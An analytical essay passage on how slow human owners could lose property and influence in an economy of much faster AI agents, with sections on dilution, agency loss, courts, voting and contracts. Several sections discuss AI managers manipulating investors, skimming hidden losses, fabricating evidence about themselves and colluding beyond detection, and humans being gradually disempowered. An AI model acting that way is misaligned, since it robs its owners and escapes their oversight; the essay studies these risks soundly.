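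MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the speed-up by compressing the events of 1925 to 2025 into ten years. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. Thirty newly independent states write constitutions within a year. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. If people sped up as well, history would be the same with different dates, but they would still think at their usual speed and many institutions would keep their schedules. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore compare this to a century of normal length in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At k = 1,000, it would be about a minute a day.

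Estimates that tie property loss to economic growth could be too low for a fast AI economy. Owners and courts had about twenty years to adjust to each recent doubling of the economy, and the loss of 10 per cent per doubling reflects what they did to protect property in that time. Owners with only a month to adjust would probably lose more.

### The case for a slower clock

AI agents do not age. Finnveden and colleagues argue that an institution staffed by sufficiently advanced AI could store copies of its staff in many places and start a fresh copy with the original values whenever a hard case came up. A thousand subjective years could then pass without a change of generation. They claim only that such stability is feasible, especially for an institution that already dominates the world. This stability would preserve whatever the institution began with, so a government hostile to human owners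 could last as long as one that protected them.

It is unclear how much ending ageing would matter. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would hold power for only four more years if nobody aged, presumably because coups, defeats and revolts would remove most of them anyway. If Sandberg is right, ending ageing would remove only a minor cause of upheaval. But Finnveden and colleagues also cite Caplan, who considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China.

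Physical bottlenecks protect property in a different way, by slowing the events that lead governments to take it, such as wars, industrial booms and the rise of new powers. A conqueror who needs six human months to build an army cannot start a war every subjective decade when k is 1,000. But physical bottlenecks do little to stop a registrar from deleting a shareholder's name, which takes almost no time.

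Institutions might also continue to depend on human decisions. If every change to property law needed a human legislature's approval, lawful expropriation would happen at human speed, however quickly ems drafted the bills. Hanson hopes that ems and humans will share closely connected legal and financial systems, which could have the same effect if the human steps stayed compulsory.

These considerations probably put different causes of loss on different clocks, in which case the losses add up. Let c, g and s be the parts of the historical loss rate that follow the calendar, growth and subjective clocks. With monthly doubling and k = 1,000, the survival rate after one human year is

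exp(−(c + 240 × g + 1,000 × s))

Suppose that nine tenths of a historical loss rate of 0.5 per cent a year follows calendar time and one tenth follows machines' subjective time. Then 60 per cent of claims survive one human year, and 8 per cent survive five. If one hundredth follows subjective time, 95 per cent survive one year, but only 6 per cent survive fifty. A slow owner has at least an even chance of keeping a claim for fifty years only if less than a five-hundredth of the rate follows subjective time.

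So property loss would follow human years only if nearly all causes of loss stayed slow, including minor ones such as a change in registration rules.

### Loss rates that fall with age

All of these calculations assume that the loss rate stays constant. Many things seem to become safer as they get older. A book that has been in print for three hundred years will probably outlast one that came out three years ago, a pattern known as the Lindy effect. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, shows that it can arise even if nothing becomes any safer. Suppose each claim has a constant loss rate, but nobody knows what it is, and any value between 0 and K is equally likely. The expected survival rate after t years is then

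(1 − exp(−K × t)) / (K × t)

With K at 1 per cent, the average loss rate is still 0.5 per cent, but 10 per cent of claims survive a thousand years, compared with 0.7 per cent under a constant rate of 0.5 per cent. On the subjective clock at k = 1,000, 10 per cent of claims survive one human year, 5 per cent survive two and 0.2 per cent survive fifty. After the first year or so, the share of claims surviving roughly halves each time the elapsed time doubles. On the growth clock with monthly doubling, 38 per cent of claims survive the first year, up from 30 per cent under the constant rate.

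As in the earlier mixture of safe and risky claims, the average loss rate falls because the risky claims disappear first. *An Exact Poisson Mixture Representation of Siler Remaining Life Expectancy* (2026) describes the falling death rate of growing children in the same way. The formula corrects the forecast for claims in general, but an owner whose claim has a loss rate of 1 per cent still faces that rate.

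Ord adds that the effect lasts only if some rates are arbitrarily close to zero. If every claim has at least a 0.1 per cent chance of being lost in each subjective year, for example through war, fewer than one in 20,000 can be expected to survive ten human years at k = 1,000.

Some institutions do become stronger with age, however. Several studies have found that older firms have lower failure rates. *Zipf's law and maximum sustainable growth* (2010) models this with two ways for a firm to fail. It can close because of an accident, the probability of which is constant, or it can shrink below the minimum size at which it can operate. Surviving firms tend to grow away from that minimum, so their risk of failing by shrinking falls while their risk of accidents stays the same. Similarly, a property system might gain precedents and loyal users as it ages but remain vulnerable to conquest.

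If institutions strengthen in subjective time, fast agents would speed up both the strengthening and the losses. After one human year at k = 1,000, their courts would have a thousand years of precedent. But the slow owner would face losses well before then, because in Ord's formula 37 per cent of claims disappear within the first hundred subjective years, or about five calendar weeks. A title that has survived three centuries of human judges would not be much safer, because its survival is evidence only that human judges respect it.

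Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution need not be perfectly stable at the start. Its founders can secure it for a few decades and use that time to secure it for centuries. At k = 1,000, a few subjective decades take a week or two of human time, so humans who wanted a say in the arrangements would need to make them before the fast economy began.

### Did losses rise when growth sped up?

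The change from farming to industry offers a rough test of the growth clock. According to Hanson's *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, world output now doubles about sixty times faster than it did under farming. If losses followed growth, yearly loss rates should also have risen about sixtyfold. Since today's rate is 0.1 to 1 per cent, farming societies should have lost only 0.002 to 0.02 per cent of claims a year, and half of all claims should have lasted 4,000 to 40,000 years.

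Property in farming societies was far less safe than it would have been if losses followed economic growth. Trammell's estimate of 0.5 per cent a year comes from institutions of roughly the past thousand years, a period mostly before industrialisation. National share markets since 1900 have had total losses at a rate of 0.1 to 0.4 per cent a year. The two figures measure different things, since Trammell's includes drift from the founder's purpose, but that estimate would have to be far too high for losses to have followed growth.

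English history also fits the calendar clock better than the growth clock. The Normans replaced almost all the great English landowners within twenty years of 1066. When Henry VIII closed the monasteries, a monastery founded in the 1130s had existed for less than half a doubling of the farming economy. Its chance of having lost its property by then was about 4 per cent on the growth clock, against 86 per cent on the calendar clock at a loss rate of 0.5 per cent a year. This comparison exaggerates the case, because historians remember the Conquest and the dissolution for how many people lost their property. A fair test would sample farming-era estates at random, but the records for that hardly exist.

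Interest rates provide indirect evidence, since lenders who expect more losses should demand more interest. Schmelzing's *Eight centuries of global real interest rates, R-G, and the ‘suprasecular’ decline* finds that real interest rates in advanced economies have fallen by 0.006 to 0.016 percentage points a year since the late Middle Ages. Over five centuries, that adds up to between 3 and 8 percentage points, while economic growth sped up enormously. If losses had risen sixtyfold from 0.5 per cent a year, they would now be about 30 per cent, which lenders could not have missed. A rise from 0.02 to 1 per cent is harder to rule out, because it would have added only about one percentage point to interest rates, which greater wealth or more patient savers could easily have offset.

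The world economy grew faster after 1950 than between 1914 and 1949, yet the rate of total loss in share markets fell from about 0.25 to 0.06 per cent a year. Both figures are based on only three losses in total, so the fall may be due to chance.

Better law could also have hidden the effect of growth. Perhaps each doubling of the economy does endanger old claims, but industrial societies learned to protect owners at about the same pace. Ogilvie and Carus (2014), in *Institutions and Economic Growth in Historical Perspective*, find that neither secure property rights nor growth emerged suddenly in England in 1688. They reject a popular account in which the Glorious Revolution of that year, when Parliament gained the upper hand over the crown, made property secure and so led to growth. English rights in land were already fairly secure in the thirteenth century. A sudden improvement in the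 law is therefore unlikely, though a gradual one over several centuries remains possible. If law did offset the effect of growth, slow owners would need it to improve just as much again within a few years.

The growth figures are unreliable. A commenter on the forum post *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, who had published a statistical model of long-run growth, thought the data were so bad that complex mathematics might reveal no more than verbal argument. Records of lost property are even worse. The test can still reject a sixtyfold rise from a rate near Trammell's, because losses that large would be impossible to overlook, but it could not detect a doubling or tripling.

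Historical data cannot show whether property loss follows calendar years or subjective years, because everyone in the record lived one subjective year per calendar year. The nearest substitute is the number of people thinking at once. The world's population is more than ten times what it was in 1600, yet yearly rates of property loss do not appear to have risen tenfold. This is mildly reassuring about a future with vast numbers of AI agents working at roughly human speed, but it is not evidence about minds running at k = 1,000.

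## Losing wealth while keeping the title

The loss rates calculated so far mostly count owners who lost a claim altogether. An owner can also end up poor while keeping a valid title, without anyone breaking the law. A company may issue new shares that dilute the owner's stake, or the asset may become obsolete. Managers and advisers may keep too much of the income, and taxes or prices may rise until the owner cannot afford to keep the asset.

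### New shares

*Dilution* occurs when an owner's share shrinks as others create new shares or new kinds of capital. It does no harm if the new shares sell at a fair price. Suppose a firm has 1,000 shares worth $1,000 each, and a retired human holds 100 of them. If the firm sells another 1,000 at $1,000, the human's share falls from 10 to 5 per cent, but the firm now has twice the assets, so the holding is still worth $100,000.

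If the managers sell the new shares to themselves at $100, the firm gains only $100,000. Each of the 2,000 shares is then worth $550, and the human's holding falls to $55,000. After five such rounds, the holding is worth about $5,000. At one round per subjective decade, managers at k = 1,000 would complete all five in 18 days. Company law in many countries lets existing shareholders buy new shares first, but this helps only those who answer the offer in time.

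### Assets that go out of date

Economists used to assume that equipment loses 5 to 10 per cent of its value a year. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, 2025) cites an estimate of 30 per cent for the graphics chips that run AI. At that rate, $100,000 of chips is worth about $17,000 after five years. If technology advanced ten times faster and the chips lost value ten times faster as a result, they would lose 97 per cent of their value in a year.

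The chips earn money while they last, so an owner who keeps replacing them may do very well, but one who spends all the income risks losing the wealth. Hanson expects capital to become less durable in the em economy, since there is little reason to build things to last when better ones will soon arrive. Slow owners would then have to reinvest more of their income, and more often, just to maintain their wealth.

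Many people's main asset is a house. Trammell and Patel call a cheap house "almost uniquely ill-suited" to a leap in automation, because it plays no part in making computers, robots or energy. The median American house costs as much as 400 acres of pasture in Montana, so little of its price usually comes from the land itself. Most of the price comes from the building and from being near other people, and both would matter less in an automated economy. Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, who own about 1 per cent of the publicly traded shares that households hold.

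### Whether old owners can buy the new capital

Industrialists overtook the old landowning class even though the landowners began with most of the capital and political power. In a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit finds convincing Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital will not save humans from a similar decline. He expects the human share of capital to fall to roughly zero.

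The usual reply is that the landowners invested badly. They could have sold or mortgaged their estates and bought a little of every new industry. A modern owner can do something close to this by buying an index fund, which holds shares in hundreds of companies, so the owner doesn't have to judge which will succeed.

But an index fund holds only publicly traded assets. Trammell and Patel note that much of each year's growth comes from small new firms that expand very fast, largely by taking business from established ones, and most of these firms are private while they grow. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent to 19 per cent since 2000, partly because more of a firm's value now lies in technology that outsiders cannot easily assess. The public has some exposure to private firms, because listed companies such as Microsoft own stakes in private ones such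 as OpenAI, and banks lend savers' money to private firms.

Investors also cannot charge a new business everything their money is worth to it, because they don't know how much it will earn. A landlord knew roughly what a field would yield and could set the rent to take nearly all the surplus. The same landlord had little idea what a cotton mill on that field would earn, so the mill owner kept much of the profit and used it to build another mill. If the law let AI agents own capital, those that understood their projects better than human investors did could build it up in the same way.

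How much this would hurt human owners depends on whether the new firms add to the old wealth or replace it. Suppose human owners' wealth grows by half each time the economy doubles. After ten doublings the economy is 1,024 times larger and human owners are 58 times richer, though their share has fallen to 6 per cent. If the new firms instead take so much business that human owners' holdings shrink by 10 per cent per doubling, they have 35 per cent of their original wealth after ten doublings. The landowners' decline was mostly a loss of share, so it is better evidence for the first outcome than for the second.

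Trammell and Patel are much more optimistic about owners as a class. Today, when rich people accumulate machines, there are too few workers to operate them, so returns fall and wages rise. Once robots can do all the work, this correction stops, and nearly all income goes to whoever owns the robots. As long as property rights hold, almost everything eventually belongs to the people who start out richest, save the most, and take enough risk to keep growing their wealth without going bankrupt.

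In this scenario, investing talent stops mattering, because AIs make the investments and everybody with the same budget gets equally good advice. Small investors still do worse, because some costs are fixed. Spending $10,000 to investigate a private firm uses up 10% of a $100,000 fortune but 0.001% of a $1 billion fortune.

In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the conclusion follows, but only with several premises the essay leaves unstated. Humans must remain the main holders of capital, and others must keep respecting their property however large it grows. Humans must also control their investments and make broadly rational decisions "in a world in which their minds are overmatched". Mowshowitz adds that AIs instructed to seek the best returns would earn them, so if AIs may own capital, they will end up with nearly all of it even if humans keep all their rights.

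Trammell and Patel propose good AI advice as a solution to the problem of skill. This works only if the adviser is loyal, and a human who cannot judge the market will also find it hard to tell whether the adviser is loyal.

### What a manager can take

*Agency loss* is what owners lose because they cannot fully watch those who act for them. It is already large at human speed. A lecture at Gresham College (2025) describes an adviser who persuaded a retiree to put their life savings into a product charging 3.5 per cent a year, when index funds could have followed the same strategy for less than 0.1 per cent. The difference in fees would consume nearly half of the savings over twenty years, and at k = 1,000, twenty subjective years pass in about a week.

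Suppose a manager at that speed charges a percentage of the fund each subjective year, so a fee is due every 8.8 hours. The table shows how much of $1 million is left after one human year.

| Fee per subjective year | Fund grows 5% per human year | Fund doubles every human month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $386,000 | $1.5 billion |
| 0.5% | $7,000 | $27 million |
| 1% | $45 | $177,000 |

A fee of 1 per cent per subjective year takes almost all of a fund's value within a calendar year if its returns are earned by the calendar year. Even a fund that grows as fast as Hanson's economy, which doubles every month, loses 82 per cent of its value in a calendar year, because that growth is only 0.83 per cent per subjective year. A return of 2 per cent per subjective year would cover the fee, but no fund can outgrow the whole economy for long.

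Owners could insist on a fee per calendar year. Competition should also push fees down, since a second copy of a good manager costs only the hardware it runs on. An em manager's wage does not depend on the size of the fund, so large funds, or small ones that share a manager, would pay a tiny percentage in fees. Hidden losses are therefore probably a greater danger than the published fee. A manager could buy assets from friends at inflated prices or lend to them at too low an interest rate, and a hidden loss of 1 per cent per subjective year would do the same damage as the fee in the table.

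### Whether cleverer agents cost their owners more

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whom Hanson quotes in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, expects agency losses to become much more serious as AI improves. Machine learning tries many strategies and keeps those that score well, so it works best for goals that can be measured quickly. A developer can train a system to persuade Bob to vote for Alice because the result is soon visible, but it is much harder to train one to help Bob work out whether Alice would create the society he wants.

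Investors can measure their account balance, or how satisfied they feel, every day, but it is much harder to measure whether a portfolio will still support them in thirty years. Christiano fears that investors will end up "surrounded by advisors who manipulate them", while people gradually lose any real influence over where society is going.

Hanson replies that economists have studied agency for decades and have not found that smarter agents are worse, other things being equal. Most of their models already assume perfectly rational agents, and the losses are usually modest. The difficulty comes from hidden actions, noisy results, and agents who are hard to replace or can easily coordinate with each other. He thinks losses should grow roughly in line with the activity, so an owner whose agents do twice as much would gain about twice as much and lose about twice as much to them.

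Hanson imagines a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs people to run the kingdom. He doubts that having abler advisers to choose from would make the child worse off. Christiano answers that the child is worse off when the neighbouring king gets much smarter advisers. To compete, the child has to defer to similarly smart advisers on matters too complex for a child to follow, and gives up more and more influence. Christiano also notes that the standard models assume both the owner and the agent are infinitely smart. Hanson replies that a few models do pair a limited owner with a perfectly rational agent, and that these show no huge extra losses.

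Another commenter noted that a fully rational owner never hires an agent who would leave them worse off than having no agent, so the standard models cannot represent a ruinous decision to delegate. In a fast economy, however, hiring an agent could be rational and still end in ruin. Suppose a human investing alone would lose half of a $1 million fortune in a year. A manager would double the fortune but keep $1.4 million, leaving the owner with $600,000. This is more than the $500,000 the owner would have had alone, so the owner hires the manager again. After five such years, about $78,000 remains. Competition between managers would prevent this if owners could tell which managers were keeping less.

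It is doubtful how far existing agency models apply. Very few have an owner who reasons less well than the agent. Most assume that courts will enforce the contract and that the owner knows every action the agent could take, and their results often change with small details of the task. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, however, treats agency economics and the common law of agency as robust frameworks for many of the problems that AI agents raise. These frameworks help to identify what makes an agent hard to control, but they offer little evidence about how much a slow owner would lose. Hanson's estimate of modest losses is therefore a reasonable starting assumption rather than a finding about AI.

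Christiano's wider fear, that humans would end up with little influence, could come true even if Hanson is right that each agent takes only a modest cut. Suppose humans own everything at the start, and each time the economy doubles, AI agents keep a tenth of the gains on human wealth and invest it at the same return. After ten doublings humans are 613 times richer and still own 60 per cent of the economy, but after fifty they own 8 per cent.

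### When owners cannot understand their agents

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, the economist Markus Brunnermeier (2026) thinks AI may create a new kind of agency problem. Under ordinary *asymmetric information*, one party knows facts that the other does not, but both could describe those facts in the same terms. Brunnermeier adds *asymmetric understanding*, in which one party can reliably predict how the other will respond, while the other's best picture of the first is systematically wrong. AI agents have learned from a vast amount of human writing, but humans often cannot translate how an AI decides into concepts they know.

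His example is the second game between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Professional commentators thought AlphaGo's thirty-seventh move was a mistake, and only later saw why it was strong. A human investor could have the same difficulty judging a strange trade, which might be brilliant, foolish or dishonest. If the investor took a week to find out which, a manager at k = 1,000 would have had 19 subjective years to make more trades.

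Owners can order an audit of a human manager and understand the findings. Brunnermeier argues that audits help much less when the decision rule itself is hidden. Asking the AI for an explanation may not help either, because the same opaque process produces the explanation. Regulators could require human approval for large trades, but approvers who get too many requests start to approve them without checking, and those who cannot understand a trade approve it blindly.

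However, owners do not always need to understand what they rely on. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, and doctors could test its effects long before scientists explained how it works in 1971. Brunnermeier argues that an AI agent, unlike aspirin, might change its behaviour or fabricate evidence about itself. A slow owner could still rely on a manager nobody understood if someone trustworthy could verify what the fund held and whether it paid out.

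How the owner pays the manager also matters. The economist Gabriel Carroll, whom Brunnermeier cites, modelled an employer who does not know everything a worker might do and wants to be safe in the worst case. Under the model's assumptions, the best contract pays the worker a fixed share of the output. Such a contract also suits a slow owner because it does not depend on how either party measures time. A manager who turned $1 million into $4.1 billion in a human year and took 10 per cent of the gain at the end would leave the owner with about $3.7 billion. But the contract works only if the manager cannot falsify the gain.

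Brunnermeier also expects passive investing to become less attractive. Index investors rely on other traders to work out what companies are worth, and humans would learn less from prices set by AI trading that nobody could interpret. This is a weaker objection to index funds than the growth of private firms, because index investors do not need to interpret prices. They only need roughly fair prices, which competition between AI traders might produce. Collusion between the traders would be a greater threat, and Brunnermeier warns that it could be very hard to detect. He proposes separate, slower markets where humans could keep trading if the fast ones failed. He presents all this as a bad scenario to prepare for, and thinks the benefits of AI in finance probably outweigh the risks.

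### Taxes and prices

Suppose a plot of land earns $50,000 a year in rent. An annual tax of $10,000 leaves its owner a decent income, but with a tax of $60,000 the owner would have to pay somebody to take the title. Trammell and Patel make the general point that nobody wants to own land if the tax is higher than the most it can earn.

A rising tax bill does not always ruin a property owner. A pensioner whose cottage stands on land worth $200,000 pays $2,000 a year at a tax rate of 1 per cent. If computing firms bid the price of the land up to $10 million, the bill becomes $100,000 and the pensioner has to sell and leave, but receives $10 million. A neighbour who rents a similar cottage also has to leave and receives nothing.

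Trammell and Patel want governments to tax capital heavily, with higher rates for larger fortunes, so that people who start with little are not left permanently poor. Large owners would lose from such a tax, but humans as a group would not if the money went to other humans. They also expect owners to escape national taxes by investing abroad. If capital earns 5 per cent a year, an owner with equal amounts in two countries needs about a decade to hold twice as much in the low-tax one just by reinvesting the income there. At 100 per cent a year, the same shift takes less than a year. Slow owners could do this too if somebody redirected their income promptly.

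Rising prices can ruin people even if no government taxes them. Suppose a retired human receives $100,000 a year from bonds and spends $20,000 of it on food, energy and housing. If the cost of these doubles every month along with the economy, it reaches $160,000 a year after three months, which the retiree can't afford even though the bonds still pay in full. Someone whose income also doubled every month would spend the same share of it on these things as before.

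*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might happen to humans in general, and distinguishes between relative and absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, humans stay rich, perhaps richer than ever, but make fewer and fewer of the economy's decisions, until almost all activity serves the operations of AI systems. In the absolute case, humans struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy, because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and firms stop maintaining the supply chains that only humans use. Some things, such as entertainment, could still be very cheap.

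Mowshowitz would happily accept the relative case if it brought him a thousand times his present wealth and an end to ageing, even if other people owned galaxies, provided that politics stayed stable enough for him to enjoy it. This seems right for goods that factories can multiply. But how much a person can buy of a resource in limited supply depends on their share of total wealth. In the earlier example, human owners became 58 times richer while the economy grew 1,024-fold. If the price of energy rose as fast as the economy, they could buy only 6 per cent as much energy as before. Somebody who had spent 2 per cent of their income on energy would need 36 per cent to buy the same amount.

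Such shortages might not come at once. Natural resources now earn only about 5 per cent of the world's income, and Trammell and Patel expect this share to stay low for a long time, though it would approach 100 per cent if robot factories and solar panels eventually filled the world. If the economy doubled every month, however, thirty doublings would take only two and a half years.

Human owners whose share of the economy falls could also lose wealth in absolute terms through politics. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economic power shapes laws, which then affect who gains economic power. Owners with 6 per cent of the economy might be comfortable under the existing tax code but have too little influence to stop a new one from taxing their land at more than it earns.

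## Monitoring, voting, suing and renegotiating on human time

An owner who sees trouble coming can monitor the managers, vote them out, sue them, or renegotiate the deal. Laws and contracts set a timetable for each of these, and the people who wrote them assumed that everyone involved would think and act at about the same speed. Many of the rules below come from Delaware, where most of the largest American companies register.

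### Monitoring

Listed American companies have traditionally reported to their shareholders every quarter. At k = 1,000, a calendar quarter holds 250 subjective years, so a single report would cover a period about as long as the history of the United States. If managers reported every subjective quarter, a new report would come out every 2.2 hours. A 60-page report takes two hours to read at 30 pages an hour, so an owner who never slept could just about keep up with one company. An owner who read for forty hours a week would get through about a quarter of the reports. An AI system could summarise them, but a summary that condensed a calendar quarter's thousand reports to the length of one would leave out 99.9% of the material, and the owner would have to trust whoever chose what to keep.

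Owners can also ask to see a company's records. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* lets a shareholder with a proper purpose demand accounts, board minutes and the papers that directors received. If the company refuses, or doesn't reply within five business days, the shareholder can go to court. With a weekend included, that wait lasts 19 subjective years. The demand must also describe "with reasonable particularity" which records the shareholder wants and why, which is hard for someone who doesn't know what the company has done in the past few hours.

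The right to see annual accounts covers the past three years. If a court counts those years on the human calendar, they would contain 3,000 subjective years of the managers' bookkeeping, far more than anyone could read. Counting in the managers' subjective years would limit the right to the past 26 hours of human time.

### Voting

Before a shareholders' meeting, the company sets a *record date*. Whoever owns shares on that date may vote, even if they sell the shares before the meeting. In Delaware, the record date must fall between 10 and 60 days before the meeting, and the company must send notice within the same limits. At k = 1,000, this interval is between 27 and 164 subjective years. A trader who sold their shares a subjective century before the meeting could therefore still vote on a merger, while the present owner could not.

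Judges have not always enforced time limits to the exact day. The drugs wholesaler McKesson once set a record date 61 days before its annual meeting, one day earlier than allowed. Chancellor Chandler of Delaware's Court of Chancery ruled that the date was invalid but let the meeting's decisions stand. The extra day hardly matters to a human, but fast shareholders would experience it as 2.7 years.

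Fast shareholders would also live a thousand years between annual elections of directors, but they could act sooner under the Delaware Code. Unless the company's charter forbids it, the holders of enough shares to win a vote can sign a written consent and act "without a meeting, without prior notice and without a vote". The other shareholders are entitled only to prompt notice afterwards. A fast majority could rewrite the bylaws several times in one night without breaking any rule about notice.

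Company votes normally go by shares, so a 5 per cent owner has 5 per cent of the votes however fast anyone thinks, but slow owners lose the chance to use them. A company may set its quorum as low as a third of the shares, and most resolutions pass with a majority of the shares present, so a little over a sixth of all shares can be enough to pass one. A 5 per cent owner who attends such a meeting has a good deal of influence. An owner who can't attend may appoint a proxy, whose authority lapses after three years unless the proxy document provides for longer.

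Hanson thinks that one vote per em would work badly in public elections, because for the price of one em at k = 1,000, somebody could run a thousand copies at human speed and get a thousand votes. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) concludes that once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a society must either change one person, one vote or regulate the making of minds. A commenter in the forum discussion *Ideas wanted democracy in an em world* objects that giving every copy a vote would lead to severe limits on legal copying, even though many ems would want to copy themselves for other reasons.

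Hanson considers votes weighted by speed more feasible. The fast em would then have as many votes as its thousand slow copies combined, so nobody could gain votes by splitting. But inspectors would have to monitor how fast every mind runs, and votes would be roughly proportional to spending on hardware. With eight billion humans and one billion ems at k = 1,000, the human share of votes would fall from 89 per cent under one vote per mind to 0.8 per cent under speed weighting.

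The frequency of elections also matters. If a term lasted four calendar years, ems could hardly regard the winners as their representatives by the end of it. Measuring the term in ems' subjective years instead would require a human to vote 250 times a year.

### Suing

A *limitation period* is the time a claimant has to start a lawsuit. Legislators set such limits because memories fade and people need to treat old disputes as closed. Owners can also lose property under other time limits, without any decision about who was right. A court may give a *default judgment* against someone who fails to answer a lawsuit in time. Under *adverse possession*, a person who openly occupies land for long enough without permission can become its owner. Unclaimed property laws require banks and companies to hand over money and shares to the state when they have not heard from the owner for some years.

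The table converts some of these periods at k = 1,000. The third column shows how long a human would have if courts counted in the fast agents' years, and the fourth shows how long fast agents would have to wait if courts counted in calendar years.

| Rule | Legal period | Human's time on the fast clock | Fast agents' wait on the calendar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing a defence, England | 14 days | 20 minutes | 38 years |
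| Answering a lawsuit, US federal courts | 21 days | 30 minutes | 57 years |
| Asking a US federal court to undo a judgment because of excusable neglect | 1 year | 8.8 hours | 1,000 years |
| Suing for breach of contract, Delaware | 3 years | 26 hours | 3,000 years |
| Bank account passes to the state, California | 3 years | 26 hours | 3,000 years |
| Adverse possession, California | 5 years | 1.8 days | 5,000 years |
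| Suing for breach of contract, England | 6 years | 2.2 days | 6,000 years |
| Adverse possession of unregistered land, England | 12 years | 4.4 days | 12,000 years |

If court deadlines ran on the fast clock, a claimant could serve a lawsuit at 11 p.m. and win by default at 11.30. By the time the owner had finished breakfast, it would be too late for most excuses to overturn the judgment.

Some of these losses are easier to reverse than others. Owners can usually reclaim unclaimed property from the state, but California sells the shares it receives, so an owner who comes forward later gets the sale price and misses any growth since. England made adverse possession much harder in 2003. When somebody who has occupied registered land for ten years applies to become its owner, the Land Registry now writes to the registered owner, who usually keeps the land by objecting within 65 business days,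 or about three months. If that period ran on the fast clock at k = 1,000, the owner would have about two hours to read the letter and object.

A judge today would read "21 days" as calendar days. Tests based on what is reasonable give human owners much less security. In England, the six years for a claim based on fraud start when the victim discovers it, or could have discovered it with reasonable diligence. In *Rules*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects that if the law still refers to a "reasonable person", that person will probably be an em. A reasonable em might read the accounts within a week of its own time, which would give a human ten minutes. Courts could therefore hold human owners to em time even if no legislature changed a deadline.

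However, the same chapter offers an argument for longer limitation periods. Ems could archive copies of themselves, and a court could consult a copy from just before a disputed event to learn what its original knew and intended. The deterioration of evidence over time would then be a weaker reason for time limits. English law already stops the limitation clock for children and for people who lack the mental capacity to sue, so judges have a precedent for giving slow humans more time to sue.

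AI can help people meet deadlines by drafting documents quickly. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examines how this has affected American federal courts, using records of about 2.8 million civil cases from fiscal years 2008 to 2025. The share of cases in which the plaintiff had no lawyer rose from 11.3 per cent before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to 16.9 per cent afterwards. This share had been almost flat before the release, then rose by about three percentage points a year.

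Cohen-Sasson then examined 12,842 complaints that such plaintiffs wrote in two kinds of case where the increase was especially large, and flagged likely AI drafts using a score based on even sentence lengths, varied vocabulary and words that AI overuses. After subtracting the share that scored as highly before ChatGPT existed, about 14 per cent of the recent complaints written without a court form appeared to be AI-assisted. The flagged complaints contained more legal citations than the others (6.0 per thousand words, against 4.4), but courts dismissed more of them (61.1 per cent, against 53.6 per cent), and the plaintiffs who filed them won no more often than the rest.

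The score cannot prove that anyone used AI, and the outcomes cover only cases that had already ended. AI may also have encouraged people with weak cases to sue. So the study is not evidence that AI makes a good case worse, but it suggests that filing a polished complaint on time is only a small part of winning.

Cohen-Sasson also warns that plaintiffs can start using a new AI tool at once, while courts must first deal with procurement, ethics and reliability. The federal courts are not yet overwhelmed, since total filings rose by only 2.9 per cent, but fast AI agents could easily change that. A court that decides 1,000 cases a year and receives 100,000 in one year would end that year with a 99-year backlog, which would also delay valid claims brought by humans.

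### Renegotiating

Economists call contracts *incomplete* because none covers everything that might happen. In the 1980s, Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued that ownership matters largely because it determines who decides in situations the contract doesn't cover. People who deal with each other for years handle these situations by renegotiating.

Suppose a human leases a field to a computing firm for 5 per cent of what the firm earns by renting out its computers there. Two weeks later, after 38 subjective years for the firm, it stops renting out the computers and uses them to design its own products. The lease does not cover income from those products. A landlord living at the firm's speed would notice, complain and agree a new formula. The human landlord may not hear about the change for a month, and until then the firm uses the field without owing any rent.

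If a gap like this opens once every ten subjective years, the landlord faces a new one every 3.7 days. Suppose each gap costs 1 per cent of the lease's remaining value unless the landlord renegotiates in time. A landlord who never renegotiates has 37 per cent of the value left after one human year and less than 1 per cent after five. One who renegotiates in time for half the gaps has 61 per cent left after a year.

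Better drafting would help, since a share of the firm's total profits would have survived the change of business, much as the colleges' grain rents survived inflation. But inflation was a danger Parliament already knew about, and a lease signed today would have to anticipate thousands of years of changes that nobody has seen.

Being slow can also be an advantage. In Ariel Rubinstein's bargaining model, two sides take turns making offers, and each loses by waiting. When offers follow each other quickly, each side's share of the gain is inversely proportional to how fast it loses by waiting. If an em manager loses a thousand times as fast as a human landlord, the landlord gets 99.9 per cent. This works only if the manager really is that impatient and nothing can happen until the human signs, but the firm in the field can carry on without a signature.

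A slow owner wants contracts that treat a failure to reply as refusal, while a fast firm wants it treated as consent. If the firm runs about 1,000 times faster than a human, a clause that infers consent after 30 subjective days without a reply would give the human 43 minutes to respond.

### A weekend away

Suppose a human in California owns 5 per cent of a Delaware computing firm worth $100 million. The firm's managers run at k = 1,000, and a parent company run by equally fast agents owns the other 95 per cent. If the human logs off at 6 p.m. on Friday and goes hiking until 9 a.m. on Monday, the managers live through a little over seven years in that time.

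The parent decides to buy the human out. Vivona's *Chancery Court Addresses Appraisal Rights in Delaware Short-Form Mergers* explains that a parent with at least 90 per cent of the shares can merge with its subsidiary without approval from the subsidiary's board or its other shareholders. The directors spend six subjective weeks on the paperwork. If the state's filing office works automatically, the merger takes effect at 7 p.m. on Friday. The human's shares, worth $5 million, become a right to $3 million in cash. The human could not have blocked the merger even by staying at the desk, because a 5 per cent stake is too small.

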